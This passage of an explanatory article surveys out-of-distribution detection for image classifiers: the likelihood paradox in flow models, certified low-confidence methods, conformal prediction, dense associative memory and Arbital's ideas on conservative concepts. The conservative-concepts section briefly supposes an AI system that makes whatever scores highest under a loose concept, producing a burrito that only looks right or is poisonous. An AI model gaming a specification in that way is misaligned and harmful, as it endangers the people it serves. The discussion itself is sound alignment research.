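A grey image can have a higher density than a typical photograph even under a model that the photographs fit perfectly. Suppose a simple model describes each of the 3,072 values by a separate bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The logarithm of an image's density is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. The amount subtracted is about 1,536 for a typical photograph and about 6,144 for static with a variance of 4. It is 0 for a grey image with every value at the average. That image therefore has the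 highest density possible, although almost no photograph looks like it.

Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar effect in a simplified version of Glow. They estimated how far the average log-density of house numbers should exceed that of CIFAR-10 photographs:

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

The three numbers measure how much more the CIFAR-10 pixels vary in each colour channel, the α's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the bell curve. Squares can't be negative, so the estimate gives house numbers a higher density whatever the network learns. The estimate is rough and assumes that both collections have the same average image. It also predicts that fading an image towards grey raises its density, which happened with both collections.

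Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on a more general formula by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Let P be the familiar images, Q the unfamiliar ones and p the model. The lead of the familiar images in average log-density is

$$D(Q\,\|\,p) - D(P\,\|\,p) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

D measures how badly the model fits a collection of images, and H, the collection's entropy, measures how varied and unpredictable those images are. Suppose the photographs have an entropy of 100 and the model fits them perfectly, so D(P‖p) is 0. The other figures are also made up.

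| Unfamiliar images | D(Q‖p) | H(Q) | Lead of the photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Random noise | 200 | 130 | 230 |

The model fits house numbers poorly, but their low entropy more than makes up for it. Uniform noise has the highest entropy of any collection of images, so a model that fits the photographs well must give it a lower average density than the photographs. Plain images have hardly any entropy, so they can score highly even if the model has never seen one.

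Kim and Yoon measured the effect with another flow model. When they trained it on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers as outliers, density had an AUROC of 2.6%, which means the model nearly always gave a house number a higher density than a CIFAR-10 image. When they swapped the two datasets, the AUROC was 99.7%. They also added faint noise to the house numbers and tested them on a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01, or 2.5 steps out of 255, brought the AUROC close to 100%, even though it didn't make the digits look less like animals.

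### High density in a tiny volume

A flow trained on photographs generates images that look like those photographs, not like house numbers, even though it assigns high density to house numbers. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) points out that the probability of generating an image from a given region depends on the density there multiplied by the region's volume. Suppose a model of a single number spreads 99.9% of its probability evenly over an interval of length 1 and the other 0.1% over an interval one millionth as long. The density in the tiny interval is about 1,000 times higher, but only one in 1,000 generated numbers falls there.

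Simple images can occupy a tiny volume because they vary in few ways. A plain image can vary only in its three colour levels, while a photograph of a cat can vary in pose, lighting, fur and background. Kamkari and colleagues measure this with the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which an image can change and keep a high density. Their detector accepts an image only if both its density and its local intrinsic dimension are high. They report that it matches or beats the best earlier methods that use the same generative models.

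Kim and Yoon's remedy instead adds noise to every image before measuring its density, and adds more to images that look unfamiliar:

1. Run the image through a ResNet-152 already trained on ImageNet.
2. Find the highest cosine similarity λ between its features and those of any familiar training image.
3. Add noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 × (1 − λ).
4. Measure the density of the noisy image and reject it if the result is too low.

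An image with a similarity of 0.9 gets noise of 0.04, and one with a similarity of 0.5 gets 0.2. Adding this noise raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 2.6% to 99.2%. But the similarity alone scored 99.5%, and the noise without the image scored 99.4%, so the density model had contributed almost nothing. In a simulation with a less reliable similarity measure, adding the density improved detection from about 76% to between 78% and 82%. However, this test used a model trained on house numbers, whose density alone had already scored above 99% against the same outliers.

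### Certified low confidence

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, use a much simpler density model whose behaviour far from the data they can prove. They fit one model to the training photographs and another to a background collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. Each is a sum of 100 bell-shaped bumps in pixel space. With M labels, the final probability of a label y is

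$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x,\text{in})\,p(x\mid\text{in})+\frac{\lambda}{M}\,p(x\mid\text{out})}{p(x\mid\text{in})+\lambda\,p(x\mid\text{out})}$$

where p(y|x,in) is the classifier's usual softmax probability and λ is the assumed ratio of background images to familiar ones, which they set to 1. Outlier exposure trains a network in the hope that its output will behave like this mixture, whereas Meinke and Hein build the mixture into the output.

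Suppose there are ten labels and the classifier gives "cat" 99%.

| p(x\|in) divided by p(x\|out) | Final probability of "cat" |
|---|---|
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1 | 54.5% |
| 0.01 | 10.9% |

The correction can lower the confidence in "cat" but never changes which label ranks highest.

The guarantee depends on making every background bump wider than every training bump. Far from all the data, the density of a narrow bump shrinks faster than that of a wide one, so the ratio of training density to background density falls towards zero and every label's probability approaches 1/M. This happens even if the classifier inside the formula is a ReLU network with nearly 100% confidence.

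The theorem gives a sufficient distance. For an image z, let x* be the nearest training image. Let μ and σ be the centre and width of the training bump nearest to z, with distance measured in widths, and let ν and θ be the centre and width of the background bump with the highest density at z. Write A for the total height of the training bumps, B for the height of that background bump, and Δ for θ²/σ² − 1. Then no label gets more than (1 + ε)/M if

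$$d(z,x^*)\;\ge\; d(x^*,\mu)+d(\mu,\nu)\left[\frac{2}{\Delta}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\right]+\frac{\theta}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\sqrt{2\log\left(\frac{M-1}{\epsilon\lambda}\cdot\frac{A}{B}\right)}$$

Take a one-dimensional example with one bump of each kind. Both are centred on the nearest training image, with widths of 1 and 2, so A is twice B. With ten labels and an ε of 0.1, no label gets more than 11% at any distance above 3.72. (The published formula leaves out the 2 before the logarithm. It would give a distance of 2.63 here, where a label can still reach 21.7%.)

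Pixel values are bounded, and a guarantee about distant points may cover few real images, so Meinke and Hein also prove a limit on confidence throughout a ball around any chosen image. They calculate the training density as if every training bump were closer to that image by the ball's radius, and the background density as if every background bump were that much farther away. If the training density is still less than about 1/89 of the background density, no image in the ball can get more than 11% confidence for any of ten labels.

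### The worst image near each noise point

To compare methods, Meinke and Hein drew 200 random noise images. Around each one, they found the largest ball in which their method guaranteed a confidence of at most 1.1 times what an even spread across the classes would give. They then searched the ball for the image that each method rated most confidently, using 500 steps and 50 restarts. A method failed on a noise image if the search found an image that it rated more confidently than the median real photograph. The table gives the failure rates.

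| Training images | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | ACET | Meinke and Hein's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| House numbers | 100% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 3.5% | 0% |

Outlier exposure failed on every noise point for all five collections. Its CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 98.8% on unaltered noise of the same kind, so the usual test had not revealed the problem.

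The zeros in the last column were guaranteed because the researchers chose balls in which their method couldn't fail. The finding is that the other methods failed there, though ACET, which also trains on the worst image near each negative, came close to a perfect result with no such guarantee.

The guarantee reduced accuracy only slightly. The error rate on CIFAR-10 was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for ordinary training. The method was no better than outlier exposure at detecting near misses. With CIFAR-100 photographs as outliers, the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC was 94.2%, compared with 95.3% for outlier exposure and 87.3% for ordinary training.

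Plain images may be a weak point here too. The centre of a bump resembles an average of many photographs, which tends to be smooth and greyish. A plain grey image could lie near such a centre, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

### An extra label that outgrows the others

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, avoid density models altogether. They add an extra class for outliers and calculate its logit from the squares of the features:

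$$z_{\text{extra}} = \sum_j w_j h_j^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0$$

The ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features, so a logit based on their squares eventually overtakes them. If both extra weights in the earlier two-feature classifier are 0.2 and the bias is −3, the cat photograph, with features (3, 1), gets an extra logit of −1, below its "cat" logit of 5. The unfamiliar image at (12, 7) gets 35.6, above its "cat" logit of 17, so the classifier now rejects it.

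Rashid and colleagues prove that no original label's confidence can approach 100% as an image's values grow without limit. They also prove that, for ReLU networks under a mild condition, the extra class eventually gets the highest confidence for almost every starting image. The squares help least when features are weak. An image with features (0, 0) gets an extra logit of only −3, and the classifier still labels it "car" with 78.3% confidence. The network has to learn from its negatives to reject such images.

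The table gives false-positive rates at 95% recall for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The far-away images are noise multiplied by 10,000, which gives pixel values that no image file could store. The ordinary tests use four collections of pictures and two kinds of noise.

| Method | Far-away images | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% |
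| Ordinary extra class | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| Bell-shaped bumps fitted to the features | 0% | 38.0% |
| Rashid and colleagues' extra class | 0% | 6.0% |

On the standard tests, the new extra class did about as well as an ordinary one, so squaring the features improved results only on inputs far from the training data. The new method is simpler to train than Meinke and Hein's, but its theorems don't limit confidence in a ball around a valid image.

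### Answers that may be empty

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels. In the version by Hechtlinger and colleagues, the set can be empty:

1. For each label, estimate the density p(x|y) from some of that label's training images.
2. Calculate the density of the label's remaining images.
3. Set a threshold that a share 1 − α of them reach.
4. For a new image, output every label whose threshold it reaches.

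If the new image comes from the same source as the training data, the set contains its correct label with probability at least 1 − α. A cat that could be a tabby or a tiger cat can get both labels, while an image unlike any class gets none. Sets based on p(y|x) don't separate these cases, because they are most likely to be empty when all labels are equally probable, which is when the set should contain every label.

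Hechtlinger and colleagues estimated density using 2,048 features from a network trained on ImageNet, rather than pixels. With an α of 0.01, their method returned an empty set of labels for all 100 of their random noise images. This is strong evidence that the method can reject noise, because such a low α makes the thresholds for assigning a label very lenient. With an α of 0.5, it also returned an empty set for all 11 Jackson Pollock paintings they tried.

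The conformal guarantee covers only familiar images, so the result on noise comes from the features, not the theorem. The method also gives some ordinary photographs no label. When the researchers set α so that half the sets contained the correct label, 25.2% of ImageNet's validation images got an empty set, and the average set held 2.7 labels. With an α of 0.7, nine of the first 20 photographs in the validation set got no label, though the method correctly labelled a cougar "cougar".

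### Memories that match prototypes

In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, Krotov and Hopfield (2017) changed how a network adds up evidence. Their network compares an image with 2,000 learned patterns, called memories, and raises the strength of each match to a power n before combining the results to choose a label. Suppose one memory matches an image with a strength of 10 and 1,000 others match it with a strength of 1. If n is 2, the strong match contributes 100 and the weak ones contribute 1,000 together, so many slight resemblances outweigh a close one. If n is 30, the strong match contributes 10^30 and the weak ones still contribute only 1,000.

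In networks trained on handwritten digits, each memory was a fragment useful for several digits when the power n was low, while most memories looked like a typical example of one digit when n was high. Krotov and Hopfield then started from faint noise and searched for images that each network would label confidently. They got speckled patterns that no person would recognise when n was 2 or 3, and readable digits when n was 20 or 30.

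The network with n = 2 had 98.5% average confidence in its own speckled images. The networks with n = 20 and n = 30 averaged about 10% in theirs, the lowest possible with ten labels. Accuracy on real digits barely fell, with error rates between 1.4% and 1.8% for all four networks. Krotov and Hopfield suggest using a high-power network to screen images for a more accurate one.

It is uncertain whether this would work for cats. A digit fills the frame and faces one way, so a few hundred prototypes cover it well, but cats appear in many poses and settings. The networks also had no convolutional layers, and one kind of search can't show that the high-power networks have no fooling images.

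### Classifiers made from image generators

A generative model can also label images directly if it estimates p(x|y) for each label. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, make this possible for photographs. To classify a picture, a program adds noise to it, uses the model to remove the noise once for each label, and picks the label with the smallest average error. If the errors for a cat photograph are 0.20 with "cat", 0.22 with "dog" and 0.25 with "car", the program picks "cat".

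This procedure still has no "none of these" option. If static has an error of 0.90 for "cat" and 0.91 and 0.92 for the other labels, the answer is again "cat", because only the comparison between labels matters, as in the earlier formula for p(cat|x). A generative classifier can reject static only if its designers also set a limit on the error or the density itself.

Such a limit runs into the same problem as with house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. A model that generates good images may therefore still fail to reject the wrong ones. A limit would probably reject static, which is hard for these models to predict, but it might accept a blank wall.

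### Conservative concepts

The AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes training a classifier to learn a conservative concept, a simple rule that fits the examples and accepts as little else as possible, rather than just any boundary that separates the positive and negative examples. *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, gives an example in which someone says that the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't.

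| Rule | Numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
| Odd numbers | Infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

An ordinary classifier is like the rule "odd numbers", which extends without limit beyond the examples. The list of four is as narrow as possible but can't recognise anything new. A conservative concept lies between them, and it is hard to choose how narrow to make it.

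One commenter objected that a learner would need more examples before "prime" counted as the simpler choice. A calculation supports this. If the positive examples are random draws from the category, each one is 9/7 times as likely under the prime rule as under the rule for odd numbers from 3 to 19. Four examples would be only 2.7 times as likely under the prime rule, and a modest preference for simpler rules would cancel that advantage. Twenty examples would be about 150 times as likely.

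Yudkowsky's main example is an AI system that must make a burrito after seeing a few examples. If it made whatever scored highest under a loose concept, the result might only look like a burrito, or be poisonous. The search for fooling images likewise produces whatever scores highest for "cat". A critic thought a system was unlikely to generalise the concept as people intend. In a comment on Arbital, Yudkowsky replied that generalising cautiously from sample burritos seems much easier than defining an ideal test that covers every poison people could detect.

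This reply is more convincing for systems that make things than for systems that classify them. A system that makes burritos can stick to typical ones and loses little by never making an odd one, but a classifier in a cat flap has to classify whatever animals arrive.

### Asking which boundary was meant

The essay *Ambiguity Detection* discusses classifiers that reliably answer "I don't know" for inputs far outside their training data. It argues that engineers can't simply teach a classifier a class called "unknown", partly because "unknown" describes the state of its knowledge, not a kind of object.

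In the discussion, a commenter pointed out that many training sets do include a "none of the above" label. The reply was that "cat", "dog" and "unknown" would then each extend indefinitely, and nothing would push the classifier to make "unknown" the default. The two discussed penalising a classifier for the share of the input space it assigns to "cat" and "dog", so that it would label everything else "unknown" unless the examples required otherwise.

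However, penalising volume might not remove the fooling images. Fort and colleagues' measurements suggest that the region of confident "cat" images can be easy for a search to find even if it fills very little of pixel space.

Another approach is to notice when the examples fit more than one boundary, a problem Arbital calls "inductive ambiguity". Suppose a classifier learns to recognise tanks from photographs in which the pictures with tanks also differ in brightness from those without. A rule about tanks and a rule about brightness both fit every label. A person might ask which rule was meant, or make new pictures that the two rules would label differently. A classifier that did the same would get information that more training on the original photographs could not provide.

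A commenter on the essay suggested a way to choose the questions. If the shaggiest picture in the training set is a dog, the classifier may learn that more shagginess always means "dog". A program could generate a much shaggier picture for a person to label. It would double the shagginess if the person says "dog" and halve it otherwise, until it finds roughly where the category ends.

### A hairless cat

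Suppose all of a classifier's training cats have fur, and it is then shown a sphynx, which is a hairless cat. "Furry animal with a cat's face" is nearly as simple a rule as "animal with a cat's face" and accepts fewer animals, so a classifier that prefers the more conservative rule will reject the sphynx. A network that relies on close matches to prototypes may also fail to recognise it. Preferring the conservative rule also excludes 9 and 15 from the number category, which is a mistake if the speaker meant odd numbers.

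Conformal prediction can reject a hairless cat even when the training set contains some. If 8 of 1,000 cats are hairless, a threshold that accepts 99% of cats can reject all eight. The guarantee still holds because it applies to cats on average, not to each kind of cat. Lowering α below 0.01 would make the classifier accept the hairless cats, but also more raccoons.

Meinke and Hein's method might accept or reject a sphynx. Its 100 bumps describe the overall colours and layout of pictures, so it might easily accept a sphynx on a familiar doormat, but it might accept a raccoon there too. Its guarantee is useful against static because static is far from every photograph, but it can't be used to tell which nearby animals count as cats.

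Ambiguity detection is better suited to this case. A classifier that detected that all its training cats had fur could show the owner a picture of a hairless cat and ask for a label. The label would supply the information missing from the photographs in the earlier example of the two cities. But training photographs share too many features, including camera angle, image compression and the absence of static, for the classifier to ask about them all. It would first need some information about which differences matter to people to choose its questions well.
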